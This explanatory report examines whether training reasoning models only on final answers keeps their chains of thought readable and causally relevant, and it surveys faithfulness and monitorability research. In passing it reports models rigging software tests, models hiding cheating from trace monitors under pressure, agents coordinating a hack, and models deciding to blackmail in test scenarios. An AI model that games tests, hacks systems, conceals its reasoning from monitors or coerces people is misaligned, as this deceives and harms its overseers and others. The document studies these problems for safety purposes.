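# Whether training on final answers alone keeps reasoning traces readable and load-bearing

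## How training on final answers works, and why people read the traces it produces

A reasoning model is a language model that writes out its working at length before it answers. This working is called a reasoning trace or chain of thought. Developers train these models largely by outcome-based reinforcement learning, in which the reward depends only on the final answer. Developers, outside investigators and automated monitors then read the traces to find out what the models were doing. This works only if the trace contributes to the answer and readers can understand it, but a model can earn the reward without meeting either condition.

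### How a model writes a trace

A language model is a neural network that predicts the next token in a text, where a token is a word or a piece of one. The network turns each token into a long list of numbers and passes these lists through a series of layers, each of which computes new numbers from the previous layer's output. These intermediate numbers are the model's activations, or internal states. The last layer gives a probability for every token in the vocabulary. A program draws one token according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the network again, so a trace of 5,000 tokens takes 5,000 runs.

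Everything the model writes becomes input for what it writes next. Once "12 × 4 = 48" is in the trace, a later step can use the 48 without computing it again. Writing a result down also carries it from the model's upper layers back to its lower ones. Information otherwise moves only upward, because each layer can use activations, including those of earlier tokens, only from the layer beneath it. Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025), in *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, conclude that any sufficiently long chain of serial steps in a transformer, the standard design, must pass through the trace at some point.

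Not every current model fits that description exactly. According to Fortune's *Reports OpenAI's Astra model uses a new more efficient AI architecture* (2026), OpenAI built part of its Astra model with "recurrent depth", a method that leaves some reasoning steps out of the written trace.

### One step of training on answers

*DeepSeek-R1* (2025), a paper by the Chinese developer DeepSeek-AI, describes in detail how the company trained its model R1-Zero. Each training step used 32 questions, and the model generated 16 outputs for each. The reward gave equal weight to whether the answer was correct and whether the trace appeared between the designated markers. No rule evaluated the trace's content. Over 10,400 steps, the model's accuracy on AIME, an American mathematics contest, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Its traces also grew much longer, although the model was not directly rewarded for length.

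As a small example of the same procedure, suppose the model is given this problem: "A box holds 12 eggs. Nora buys 4 boxes and breaks 5 eggs. How many whole eggs does she have?" The model answers four times, writing a new trace each time, and the checker compares only the final number with the correct answer, 43.

| Sample | Trace | Answer | Reward | Credit to each token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 12 × 4 = 48. 48 − 5 = 43. | 43 | 1 | +0.25 |
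| B | Eggs are fragile. 12 × 4 = 48. 48 − 5 = 43. | 43 | 1 | +0.25 |
| C | 12 × 4 = 46. 46 − 5 = 43. | 43 | 1 | +0.25 |
| D | 12 × 4 = 48. 48 + 5 = 53. | 53 | 0 | −0.75 |

A sample's credit is its reward minus the group's average reward, which is 0.75 here. *On the Policy Gradient Foundations of Group Relative Policy Optimization* (Mishra, Chakraborty and Kapusuzoglu, 2026) gives the general rule that if k of R samples are right, each right one gets 1 − k/R and each wrong one gets −k/R. DeepSeek-AI also divides by the standard deviation of the rewards, which would turn the credits here from +0.25 and −0.75 into +0.58 and −1.73. The credits in a group always sum to zero. If all four answers are right, or all four are wrong, every credit is zero and the model learns nothing from the problem.

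The training program then changes the network's weights in the direction

Σᵢ (rᵢ − r̄) · Σₜ ∇ log p(token t of sample i, given everything before it)

where rᵢ is the reward of sample i, r̄ is the group average, and ∇ log p is the change in the weights that would make that token likelier at that spot. A positive credit therefore makes a token likelier in its context and a negative one makes it less likely, while a credit of zero, as *DRACO* (2026) puts it, "leaves it untouched".

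The term (rᵢ − r̄) has no index t, so every token in a sample gets the same credit. "Eggs are fragile" gets +0.25, the same as the subtraction that produced 43. Sample C contains two mistakes that cancel, and training reinforces both. Sample D multiplies correctly, but training makes that multiplication less likely, along with the bad addition. Over the whole group, the correct product 48 gets a total of 0.25 + 0.25 − 0.75 = −0.25 and the wrong product 46 gets +0.25, so the model becomes slightly worse at the arithmetic in this step.

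Samples like C also occur in experiments. In *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces*, Puduppully, Iyer and colleagues (2026) trained small models on valid traces for synthetic school mathematics problems, where a program can check every line of working. The share of the models' correct answers that came with an invalid trace was 0.5% on problems with 15 operations, the longest in training, and 31.6% on problems with 23. About half of those invalid traces passed every check of form and arithmetic. In most of these, a step used the wrong quantity that happened to have the right value, or a later multiplication by zero removed the error. These models learned by imitation and not from rewards, but a final-answer checker would have rewarded all of the samples with invalid traces because their answers were correct.

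Training still distinguishes a useful step from padding, but only statistically, over many samples. On average, the push on a token is proportional to the chance of a right answer if the model writes that token, minus the average chance over everything it might have written at the same point. If writing 48 leads to a right answer nine times in ten and writing 46 only one time in ten, the pushes favour 48 over thousands of samples. This is the intuition behind the claim in the title of Wen, Liu and colleagues (2026), *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*. The remark about fragile eggs doesn't change the chance of success, so its pushes cancel on average, leaving only noise, and training neither requires nor removes such text. A step that does help becomes more likely whether or not a human could read it.

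Some researchers see the uniform credit as a defect to fix. *DRACO* and *Giving Credit Where It's Due* (2026) both give each step its own credit, and the second aims to train the model to leave redundant text out of the trace.

Most training recipes also include a supervised warm-up before the reinforcement learning. The developer trains the model to reproduce example traces token by token, so that it starts from their style. DeepSeek-AI skipped this step for R1-Zero, whose traces mixed English and Chinese, but used thousands of conversational examples for its successor, R1.

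During reinforcement learning, a KL penalty discourages the model from moving its word probabilities away from those of a reference model. DeepSeek-AI gave this penalty a weight of only 0.001 and replaced the reference with the latest model every 400 steps, so the reference changed as the model did.

A length limit cuts a sample off after a set number of tokens (32,768 for R1-Zero at first, later 65,536), and a trace that has not reached an answer by then receives no accuracy reward. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) lists such limits among the ways training could make traces less informative, because they give models an incentive to reason less.

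### Why people read traces

The practical reason to read traces is that they have revealed misbehaviour. OpenAI's *Detecting misbehavior in frontier reasoning models* (2025) describes using an older model, GPT-4o, to read a newer model's traces while the newer model was learning to program. The newer model had to make a set of software tests pass, and it sometimes rigged them. It often wrote this plainly in its traces, with phrases such as "Let's hack". A monitor that saw both the traces and the actions caught far more of this than one that saw only the actions.

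Investigators have since used traces as evidence after a real incident. In August 2026, three researchers spent six days at OpenAI reconstructing how a group of its agents had coordinated a multi-day hack of the company Hugging Face. They published the results as METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). Puduppully and colleagues note that the investigators worked from the agents' raw traces, including one in which an agent considered giving up its own success for the good of the group.

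Korbak and colleagues, who work at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and other organisations, make the general case for reading traces in a position paper. They argue that outcome-based training treats a trace much as it treats activations: nothing grades the trace directly, and it changes only through its contribution to a well-rewarded answer. A trace can therefore contain things that training would punish in an answer, such as an intention to cheat.

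The authors then give two reasons to expect such things to show up in the text. The first is necessity, because hard tasks need working memory, and a transformer has to use the trace as that memory when a task takes a long chain of steps. Pretraining on human writing also makes models strongly inclined to use words in their ordinary senses. So if the gravest harms, such as a model secretly copying itself out of its developer's control, take long planning, some of that planning should appear where a monitor can read it. The second reason is propensity, meaning that models tend to write out their reasoning even when they don't have to. The authors put less weight on this because the tendency can change.

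The necessity argument is the stronger of the two, but it depends on the premise that the most serious harms require long reasoning, which the paper leaves open. The paper also concedes that a trace can show harmless reasoning while the harmful part stays in the activations. It calls monitorability "fragile" and names several things that could destroy it. More reinforcement learning on outcomes might make traces less readable as English. Developers might start to grade the traces, or grade outputs in a way that indirectly changes the traces. New architectures might do the long reasoning without writing it down.

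Since then, the industry has continued to monitor traces but expects less from it. The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Issue Brief on Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2026) calls trace monitoring a valuable layer of defence but "not a silver bullet". OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra reports that the model is less monitorable than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and less likely to put incriminating information in its trace. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist and a co-author of the position paper, has written that "our ability to rely on CoT monitoring is progressively diminishing", as quoted in *Astra is hard to monitor*.

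### Four properties that come apart

Arguments about traces often run together four different properties.

A trace is load-bearing if the model would not reach the same answer without it. A capable model can solve a simple arithmetic problem without writing out the steps, so its trace there is not load-bearing, but it would probably need the written steps for a chain of fifty such problems. Measuring this requires a careful comparison of the model's answers with and without the trace.

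A trace is legible if a human or another model can follow it as ordinary language. For example, a reader can follow "12 × 4 = 48, minus 5" but not the same sum written in a code of the model's own.

A faithful trace reports the factors that produced the answer. If the prompt includes the note "answer key: 43" and the model copies that number, a faithful trace mentions the note.

OpenAI defines monitorability as a monitor's ability to predict properties of interest about a model's behaviour. It depends on which monitor reads the trace and which property it is trying to predict. For example, a trace containing "Let's hack" makes cheating easy to predict but doesn't help predict whether the model favours one sex over the other.

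A trace can have any one of these properties without any other. Five invented cases cover all the combinations. In the last column, the property to predict is the subject of the row, which is the method used, the copying, the cheating or the bias.

| Trace | Load-bearing | Legible | Faithful | Monitorable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A long calculation, accurately recorded in a code the reader cannot break | yes | no | yes | no |
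| A tidy derivation of an answer that the model copied from a leaked key | no | yes | no | no |
| "Let's hack", before a cheat the model would have carried out anyway | no | yes | yes | yes |
| Nonsense syllables that appear only when the model cheats, as the reader has noticed | no | no | no | yes |
| Sums that a hiring decision needs, silent about the marks lost for an applicant's home town | yes | yes | no | no |

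Experiments have separated the readability of traces from their usefulness in several ways. Puduppully and colleagues trained one model on well-formed traces that belonged to other problems. It wrote such traces itself and still answered 82% of problems within its training range correctly. A model trained without traces answered 88% correctly, so the fluent text did not improve accuracy. Another model learned from traces with the first 30% of sentences scrambled into a jumble of tokens. None of its traces passed the checker, yet it solved 75% of problems with 15 operations, against 25% for the model without traces. Its traces were useful though partly unreadable, but the scrambled part may not explain the gain. When every sentence was scrambled, accuracy over the training range fell to 67%, below that of the model without traces.

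The usual test of faithfulness is to plant a hint and check whether the trace mentions it. Exame's *IA escreve justificativas falsas para as próprias respostas* (2026), a Brazilian news report, describes an Anthropic experiment of April 2025 in which Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in 25% of the cases where it had used it, and DeepSeek R1 in 39%. Those figures may overstate how often traces are unfaithful. Kerem Zaman and Shashank Srivastava later showed that a hint can shape the written steps without being named, and that for some models, more than half of the traces that failed the hint test were faithful by other measures.

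Legible text can even mislead a monitor. Exame also reports a simulation by the UK AI Security Institute in which GPT-6.2 Astra looked for violations by GPT-6 Astra. The monitor missed 19% of them when it saw only the record of actions, and 51% when it also saw the full trace. OpenAI's 2025 coding experiments found the opposite effect. The size of the effect in the simulation is uncertain because OpenAI's published account includes neither the number of records nor an explanation.

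A trace can become more monitorable without becoming more load-bearing. In *Monitorability as a Free Gift*, Xiong, Chen and Lakkaraju (2026) studied the rise in monitorability that sometimes accompanies early outcome-based training. They attribute it mainly to less varied responses and more attention to the prompt, rather than to stronger causal reliance on the trace.

There are two questions about training, and each applies to all four properties. The first is what happens when training rewards only the answer, including whether the answer comes to depend on the trace and whether the trace stays in ordinary language. The second is what happens when training puts pressure on the trace, meaning that any part of the training signal rewards some trace contents more than others for reasons other than their help in reaching the answer. OpenAI applied one form of this pressure in its 2025 coding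 experiments by lowering the reward whenever the monitor found signs of cheating in a trace. The model cheated somewhat less often, but the monitor missed almost all of the remaining cheating.

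## What it means for an answer to depend on its trace, and how that is measured

### Dependence as a causal question

A model can write a trace before its answer without using the trace to produce the answer. It may have computed 43 while processing the question about the eggs, then written a derivation that ends there. To test this, an experimenter has to keep the question the same, change or remove the trace, and see whether the answer changes. Because models sample their answers, the experimenter compares the probability of an answer with and without the original trace. If a model answers 43 with probability 0.95 after its own trace and 0.30 without one, the trace raised the probability by 0.65.

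Changing a trace and removing it can give different results. Suppose a model can solve the egg problem without writing anything. It still answers 43 if an experimenter deletes its trace. But if the experimenter changes "12 × 4 = 48" to "12 × 4 = 46", the model may continue from the altered number and answer 41. An edit that changes the answer shows that the model uses its trace, but only removal tests whether the model needs it, which is what load-bearing means in the strict sense.

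Korbak and colleagues rely on the same difference when they distinguish between a model needing to write its reasoning down and tending to do so. They point out that the usual tests do not separate the two, and that it is unclear how much of the misbehaviour caught by monitors was visible because the model had to write it down. The need lasts as long as the model cannot do the task any other way, whereas the tendency could disappear sooner.

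### The argument from serial computation

The main reason to think that models sometimes need their traces concerns serial computation, meaning steps that must happen one after another because each uses the result of the last. The argument runs as follows:

1. For each token, a model can perform only a limited number of operations in sequence.
2. Some tasks need a longer sequence than that.
3. Only written tokens can extend the sequence.
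4. So on those tasks, the trace must carry intermediate results.

*Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth* (Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah, 2026) quantifies premise 1 by measuring a model's opaque serial depth, the longest chain of basic operations it can perform between one readable token and the next. Each operation combines at most two numbers, so adding eight numbers takes three rounds of pairwise addition. By this count, the 27-billion-parameter version of Google's Gemma 3 can perform at most 11,662 operations in a row at its maximum text length. The limit rises with text length because the model has more earlier tokens to combine, but doubling the length adds only 20 operations.

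Sheffield, Westover and colleagues (2026), in *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth*, give an approximate formula for a standard transformer:

depth ≈ L · (4⌈log₂ d⌉ + ⌈log₂ S⌉ + 17)

Here L is the number of layers, d is the length of the list of numbers that represents each token, S is the number of tokens in the text, and ⌈ ⌉ means rounding up. A model with 60 layers, d = 4,096 and S = 131,072 has a limit of 60 × (48 + 17 + 17) = 4,920. They found no open-weight reasoning model with a limit above 17,000. Looped architectures, which run the same layers several times for each token, can raise the limit much further. These figures are upper bounds on the number of operations such as additions and multiplications, and a single step of reasoning that a person would recognise probably uses many of them.

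Support for premise 2 comes from complexity theory. A transformer with a fixed number of layers that answers directly can solve only problems in a class called TC⁰, roughly the problems that circuits of fixed depth can solve however long the input is. Pfau, Merrill and Bowman (2024), in *Let's Think Dot by Dot*, list some problems outside this class, such as deciding whether two points in a network are connected or finding the combined effect of a series of shuffles.

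These results concern inputs that grow without limit, and results of this kind often rest on widely believed but unproved conjectures, so they don't rule out that a large model could solve any particular problem of ordinary size. The length of a trace is also a poor guide to whether the model needed it, because a task with many written steps may have a short parallel solution. For example, one can find where a ball ends up after 1,000 swaps of cups in about ten rounds, by combining the swaps in pairs, then combining the pairs, and so on. The number of rounds still grows with the number of swaps, so a fixed number of layers must eventually fall short, but a model with 60 layers might handle a great many swaps first.

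Premise 3 holds for a standard transformer because only written tokens return information to the bottom layer. *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (2024) proves that with T written steps, a transformer with a fixed number of layers can solve any problem that a logical circuit with T gates can solve. In its experiments, traces greatly improved accuracy on combining shuffles and similar tasks, especially for models with few layers. According to *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (2023), a number of steps that grows with the logarithm of the input's length adds little power, while a number proportional to the length adds more. For an input of 1,000 tokens, the first is about ten steps and the second about 1,000.

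The premise does not hold for models that pass activations rather than tokens from one step to the next. Sheffield and colleagues note that the opaque depth of such a model is the depth of one step multiplied by the number of steps.

If the premises hold, some information has to pass through the trace on hard enough tasks, but a person may not be able to read it. Korbak and colleagues accept that a model could give its tokens entirely different meanings. Their case for expecting ordinary language relies on a separate assumption about pretraining, not on depth.

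The depth measures depend on a similar assumption about which tokens count as readable. Sheffield and colleagues count a token as readable if pretraining gave it an ordinary meaning and the developer hasn't since modified the model to treat it as another kind of data. Normal reinforcement learning doesn't change which tokens count, so a model keeps the same depth even if its traces turn into gibberish during training. The researchers chose this rule so that a developer can calculate the depth before training begins. A low depth therefore means that long reasoning must pass through tokens, but not that anyone will understand them.

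The conclusion also doesn't cover tasks a model can do without a trace, or the short, easy parts of hard tasks, which the model can compute in its activations.

### Cutting and corrupting traces

Experiments are needed to determine whether a particular model depended on a particular trace. Many of the current methods go back to *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Lanham, Chen and colleagues, 2023), which tested a 175-billion-parameter assistant on eight sets of multiple-choice questions, collecting 100 traces per question. The traces averaged only four sentences, and the model wrote them because the prompt asked it to think step by step, not because reinforcement learning had trained it to reason at length.

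The early-answering test cut each trace after every sentence and prompted the model for an immediate answer. If that answer matched the one given after the full trace, the remaining sentences had not changed it. The trace changed the answer more than 60% of the time on AQuA, a set of algebra word problems, but less than 10% of the time on three sets of science questions.

In another test, a language model rewrote one sentence of the trace to include a mistake, and the assistant continued from there. One problem asked for 24% of 30%, which is 7.2%. With the 24% changed to 20%, the trace reached 6%, which wasn't among the choices. The assistant then picked 4.67% instead of the correct 7.2%, so it was clearly using the trace. The two tests ranked the eight question sets in almost the same order.

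Answers can depend heavily on traces that barely improve accuracy, and a load-bearing trace can lead a model to the wrong answer. On LogiQA, a set of logic questions, traces raised accuracy by only one percentage point, yet answers depended on them more than they did on any other set except AQuA. On HellaSwag, a text-completion task, traces lowered accuracy by almost five points.

*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) uses a simpler test, which replaces the whole trace with three dots and scores 1 if the answer changes and 0 if it doesn't. The test doesn't repeat the dots because earlier work found that repeated filler gives less reliable measurements.

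### Causal Importance and Sufficiency of Reasoning

A yes-or-no score misses cases where the model keeps its answer but becomes much less sure of it. Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026), in *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*, use probabilities instead. Their Causal Importance of Reasoning (CIR) takes the answer the model actually gave and asks how likely that answer would have been if the trace had stopped after its first token, its second, and so on to the end:

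CIR = (1/T) · Σₖ JS(pₖ, p_T)

T is the number of tokens in the trace, pₖ is the probability of the answer after the first k tokens, and p_T is its probability after all of them. JS is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a measure of how far apart two probability distributions are. For two yes-or-no probabilities p and q it is

JS(p, q) = H((p + q)/2) − (H(p) + H(q))/2

where H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p) is the uncertainty of a yes-or-no event in bits. JS is 0 when p and q are equal, and 1 when one is 0 and the other is 1.

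Here are two invented traces, each cut at four points instead of at every token. Both end with a probability of 0.9.

| Point in the trace | Trace A: probability | Trace A: JS | Trace B: probability | Trace B: JS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 0.531 | 0.88 | 0.0007 |
| 2 | 0.1 | 0.531 | 0.9 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.2 | 0.397 | 0.9 | 0 |
| 4 (the end) | 0.9 | 0 | 0.9 | 0 |
| Average (CIR) | | 0.365 | | 0.0002 |

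In trace A, the answer becomes likely only in the last quarter. In trace B, it is already likely at the first cut, and the rest of the trace hardly changes its probability.

Sufficiency of Reasoning (SR) tests whether the text of the trace is enough to determine an answer. The procedure deletes the model's answer wherever it appears in the trace. A verifier model then answers twice, once from the question and the edited trace and once from the edited trace alone. SR is 1 if the verifier's two answers agree and 0 if they don't. The main experiments use OpenAI's GPT-4o mini as the verifier.

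For the egg problem, the trace "12 × 4 = 48. 48 − 5 =" leads the verifier to 43 with or without the question, so SR is 1. The trace "Work out how many eggs she bought and subtract the broken ones" doesn't help the verifier reach 43 without the question, so SR is 0.

SR is computed without the model that wrote the trace, so it can be 1 even when that model ignored the derivation. A trace that repeats the question also scores well, and Yu and colleagues use a stricter version of SR that also deletes paraphrases of the question. SR compares the verifier's two answers only with each other, so agreement on a wrong answer counts too. CIR, by contrast, can be high for text that nobody can follow if the text moves the model towards its answer. Yu and colleagues use the two scores together and find that training on answers alone does not reliably raise either.

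### Filler that helps

A row of dots between a question and its answer gives a transformer more positions at which to compute, but contains no reasoning. Lanham and colleagues replaced traces with dots and found that accuracy did not improve over answering directly. On some question sets it fell slightly. They thought this might be because the model had not seen such input in training.

Pfau and colleagues showed that transformers can learn to use dots in place of written reasoning. They trained a small, 34-million-parameter model to decide whether any three items in a list add up to zero. Each item is a short row of digits, and items are added digit by digit, keeping only the last digit of each sum. The model can use the activations at each dot to add one pair of items, then use the next layer to find a third item that completes the sum. It reached perfect accuracy with dots but did poorly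 without them, even after five times as many training steps. It learned to use the dots only when the training data also included worked solutions that split the problem into these parallel pieces.

Some large models now benefit from filler without such training. In Brauer, Mayrink Verdun and Marks (2026), *Reading Between the Dots*, filler raised the accuracy of DeepSeek V3 on short chains of equations from 31% to 61%, and that of Kimi K2 from 18% to 36%. Filler helped less on other tasks. DeepSeek V3 improved only from 21% to 24% at adding two recalled numbers, such as the atomic numbers of tungsten and carbon. A third model, Qwen 3 480B, gained a little on one task and nothing on addition.

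The effect also appears in Kimi K2.5, a model trained to reason with reinforcement learning. When the experimenters suppressed its trace, filler raised its accuracy on the equations from 31% to 46%. In a separate test, the model wrote the filler itself in 71% of attempts, and in those attempts 25 dots raised its accuracy from 28.7% to 39.2%.

The experimenters then checked whether the activations at the dots affected the answer. They took 409 pairs of equation problems with the same arithmetic but a different hidden value, and copied the activations at the dots from one problem (the source) into the other. This changed the answer in 34.7% of pairs. In 6.4%, the model gave the source problem's answer. Most of the changes only damaged the answer, but the source problem's answer also rose from about 236th to 15th in the model's ranking of possible answers, which random damage wouldn't explain.

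The dots are load-bearing by the removal test. But counting or reciting the alphabet works about as well, so the answer depends on having some text at those positions and hardly at all on what the text is. Removing a real trace takes away both its content and the extra computation. To separate these effects, an experimenter has to compare the trace with filler of the same length as well as with no trace. If the filler works as well as the trace, the trace's content didn't contribute to the answer.

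Filler doesn't undermine the serial argument, because a dot is the same whatever the model has computed, so it can't carry a result back to the bottom layer. Pfau and colleagues note that a transformer with filler stays within TC⁰ unless the amount of filler grows faster than any power of the input's length. Filler lets the model do more computation in parallel, but not longer sequences of steps. Brauer and colleagues' observations of the inside of DeepSeek V3 fit this. With dots, the intermediate values of the equations appeared in the same order of layers as when the model answered immediately, but spread over more positions. With a written solution, each value appeared just before the model wrote it down. They made the comparison visually and on one task, so it is suggestive at most.

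### Checks and duplicate steps

Suppose a model solves a problem in the first 100 tokens of a trace and spends the next 900 checking the result. The probability of its answer is 0.1 up to token 100 and 0.9 from then on. CIR is then 0.1 × 0.531, or about 0.05, and Yu and colleagues call a score below 0.15 low. If the model had stopped after 200 tokens, CIR would have been about 0.27, even though it would have solved the problem in the same 100 tokens. A low CIR can therefore mean that the model could already give the answer before the trace began, or only that the trace continued long after the model reached the answer. The probability at the start of the trace distinguishes these cases, but it can't be recovered from the average.

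The checking is harder to classify. Deleting it changes nothing here, because the calculation was right. But if the calculation had been wrong, the check might have corrected it. Zhao, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Can Aha Moments be Fake?*, test for this by slightly changing the numbers in a trace and asking for an answer straight after the step in question. They do so under two conditions:

- Necessity: with all the earlier steps intact, how much does the probability of the original answer change when this step is altered?
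- Sufficiency: with all the earlier steps altered, how much does it change when this step is altered too?

A step's True-Thinking Score is the average of the two changes, ignoring their signs. A check that the model uses has low necessity and high sufficiency, because it restores the right answer when the earlier steps are wrong. Zhao and colleagues found such checks, as well as correct checks that the model ignored.

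The same method handles duplicate steps. Suppose a trace derives 43 in two independent ways. Deleting either derivation alone leaves the answer unchanged, so removing one step at a time would wrongly suggest that neither matters. Say that altering the second derivation lowers the probability of 43 from 0.95 to 0.93 when the first is intact, and from 0.80 to 0.10 when the first is also altered. The score is the average of the two changes, 0.02 and 0.70, which is 0.36. The method also tests the first derivation fairly, because the model has to answer before the second appears.

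Many steps have almost no effect even by this more generous standard. On MATH, a set of competition problems, more than 30% of the steps written by Kimi K2.6 scored 0.005 or less, as did nearly 60% of those by Qwen3.6-35B. These steps might have scored low individually because they were redundant with one another. To test that, Zhao and colleagues removed the lowest-scoring half of the steps together from the traces of another model, Nemotron3-Super-120B, and its accuracy was largely unchanged. Removing the highest-scoring steps quickly lowered it.

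### Edited traces as unfamiliar input

In all these tests, the model is given text that it would not have written. A model that has never had to answer from half a trace may fail because the input is unfamiliar, even if it didn't need the missing half. That would make the trace look more important than it is.

Unfamiliar text can also cause the opposite error. Von Recum, Girrbach and Akata (2026), in *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?*, took problems that nine open-weight reasoning models could all solve, altered the models' traces at five points and let the models continue. The models nearly always recovered. After a paragraph about slavery and the American Constitution appeared in the middle of an arithmetic problem, one model wrote that this had nothing to do with its two-digit number and resumed the problem. The model had detected the irrelevant text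 and worked around it in writing, but a mistake-insertion test would record only an unchanged answer, from which a researcher might conclude that the trace was idle. Irrelevant paragraphs made traces between 53% and 665% longer, depending on the model.

When another model paraphrased the trace up to a certain point without changing its meaning, accuracy fell more consistently than after any other change, including the insertion of false statements. Seven of the nine models also wrote shorter traces. The paraphrases had removed phrases such as "wait" and "let me check", and the models continued in the same confident style, with about half the usual share of sentences expressing doubt. Lanham and colleagues had found that paraphrasing made almost no difference, but their model's four-sentence traces left it little room to correct itself.

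One remedy is resampling, in which the model writes the replacement text itself. *Thought Branches* (2025) studies scenarios in which a model may decide to blackmail someone or report wrongdoing. Inserting sentences that were written by hand, taken from other models or copied from the same model's other traces had little effect on these decisions, and the models often ignored or quickly overrode them. Replacements that the model generated at that point in the trace had much larger effects, and in some cases eliminated the blackmail or the reporting. Sentences about self-preservation had little influence under every method, so resampling doesn't make every sentence look important.

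The remedy for shortened traces is to train the model on them so that they become familiar. Zhao and colleagues trained a smaller model, Nemotron3-Nano-30B, on 300 traces with the lowest-scoring steps removed. Its average trace on MATH fell from 732 tokens to 488, and its accuracy stayed at 88%. Yu and colleagues train separate copies of a model to answer without a trace. If such a copy does as well as the original, the task doesn't require a trace. The original may still have relied on its trace, though, because the copy was trained differently and may solve the problem in another way.

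## Whether rewarding only the answer makes answers depend on traces

Outcome-based reinforcement learning favours steps that raise the chance of a right answer, so it should make answers depend on traces wherever the model scores better by writing the steps out. If the model can learn to produce the answer directly, the reward does not favour using the trace. The experiments are mostly consistent with this, although some seem to conflict because they measured different properties.

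### Forty tasks, trained separately

Yu and colleagues ran the most direct test, using Qwen2.5-3B, a small open-weight model. They chose 40 tasks that the model could already do some of the time from ReasoningGym, a collection of exercises that a program can grade, such as geometry problems, small sudokus and matrix rotations. For each task, they trained the model on 20,000 examples, rewarding the answer and limiting the trace to 1,024 tokens. The model had already learned to follow instructions but had no earlier reinforcement learning of this kind.

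CIR measures how much the probability of the answer shifts when an experimenter cuts the trace short. It fell on 19 of the 40 tasks and ended below 0.1 on 18. SR, which tests whether the trace is enough to determine the answer without the question, fell on 17.

On geometry problems, the traces tended to include slopes, line equations and a final intersection, and both scores rose. On a task that applies a list of operations to a matrix, accuracy could improve while the traces shrank to a plan that left out the intermediate matrices. In an extreme case, Llama 3.2-3B, trained on the same tasks, ended up writing just "reasoning process here" as its trace for futoshiki, a number puzzle. It copied those words from the prompt's description of the format.

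These traces are short and vague, which doesn't fit another possible cause of a low CIR, a long stretch of checking after the model has reached its answer. Yu and colleagues also used the same settings to train copies of the model that had to answer immediately. On tasks where CIR and SR both ended below 0.15, the copies that wrote traces scored 0.053 lower on average than the copies that answered directly, on a scale from 0 to 1, so the model could learn as much without a trace. On tasks where either measure ended high, the copies that wrote traces scored 0.18 higher.

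CIR and SR rose reliably only on tasks where accuracy rose by more than 50 percentage points. SR fell on 63% of the other tasks. Across tasks, changes in accuracy correlated much more strongly with changes in SR (rank correlation 0.57) than with changes in CIR (0.17, which could easily be chance).

Fifty points isn't a sharp boundary either. When the researchers trained the model on the hardest level of MATH, a set of competition problems, accuracy rose by 45 points, from 0.11 to 0.56, but CIR still rose from 0.23 to 0.51 and SR from 0.23 to 0.42.

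Neither score measures whether the reasoning is valid. In a sample trace from the MATH run, the trained model reaches the correct answer through invalid reasoning. The problem asks for the area of the region where y ≥ |x| and y ≤ 3 − |x|, which is a square with an area of 4.5. The trace describes a triangle with the wrong corners, then computes half of 6 × 1.5, which is also 4.5.

### Warm-up traces and added rewards

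Low scores could mean that a task doesn't benefit from written reasoning, or that the model never found a useful way to reason about it. Yu and colleagues tested the second possibility on eight tasks where CIR and SR had ended near zero. Before the reinforcement learning, they gave the model a supervised warm-up on reasoning traces, without the final answers, from OpenAI's o3-mini, which they had prompted to explain each solution as if to a student.

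| Expert traces in the warm-up | CIR at the end of training | SR at the end of training |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | about 0.05 | below 0.1 |
| 2 or 8 | 0.18 to 0.28 | 0.45 to 0.5 |
| 64 | about 0.4 | about 0.65 |
| 512 | about 0.4 | about 0.75 |

With the larger warm-ups, accuracy finished between 0.5 and 0.63, compared with about 0.3 without one. So written reasoning could help on these tasks. The model trained on answers alone had settled into answering directly, which was less accurate, and the reward didn't change that. Some of the gain may instead come from the expert traces showing the model how to do the tasks. Most developers use a warm-up, so traces may become idle less often in their models than in this experiment.

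The second remedy needs no expert traces. The researchers added each sample's SR or CIR to its reward, with the same weight as a correct answer. To save computation, they estimated CIR from ten cuts instead of a cut at every token. Rewarding either measure generally raised the other too, and final accuracy stayed about the same as with the outcome reward alone. In repeat runs with the CIR reward, accuracy rose more slowly at first. On tasks where the model started near zero, the added rewards didn't reliably improve accuracy, since they contain no information about how to do the task.

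A model could earn the SR reward by copying the question into its trace, but the stricter version of SR, which guards against this, also rose. There was no equivalent test for CIR, which a model might raise just by withholding any sign of the answer until the end of the trace, although SR rose too, which is some reassurance.

Some of the sample traces are less reassuring. In one task, the model must work out how many swaps would make a string of ones and zeros alternate. A trace from the model trained with the CIR reward is mostly two lists of three-digit numbers with no visible connection to any string, followed by "The answer is: 557". The answer may well depend on those numbers, but a reader couldn't check them.

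### Better traces with less influence

Traces can become more useful while the model that writes them relies on them less. In *Of Chains and Gains*, Li, Zhu and colleagues (2026) studied models that take an image, write a trace about it and then rate the image's quality. The reward depended on agreement with human ratings. After training, they replaced each trace with one the same model had written about another image, or with filler of the same length. The table gives the rank correlation between the models' ratings and the human ratings, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is none, with model sizes in billions of parameters.

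| Model | Its own trace | Another image's trace | Filler |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7B, before training | 0.60 | 0.05 | 0.65 |
| 7B, after training | 0.89 | 0.81 | 0.89 |
| 32B, before training | 0.58 | −0.04 | 0.59 |
| 32B, after training | 0.82 | 0.39 | 0.81 |

Before training, the wrong trace destroyed the agreement because the models rated the image described in the trace instead of the actual image. After training, the 7B model mostly ignored the wrong trace, but the 32B model still followed it to a considerable extent. Filler barely reduced the agreement before or after training, so the models could have given their scores without the traces, which were never load-bearing in the strict sense. Training reduced the traces' influence on those scores.

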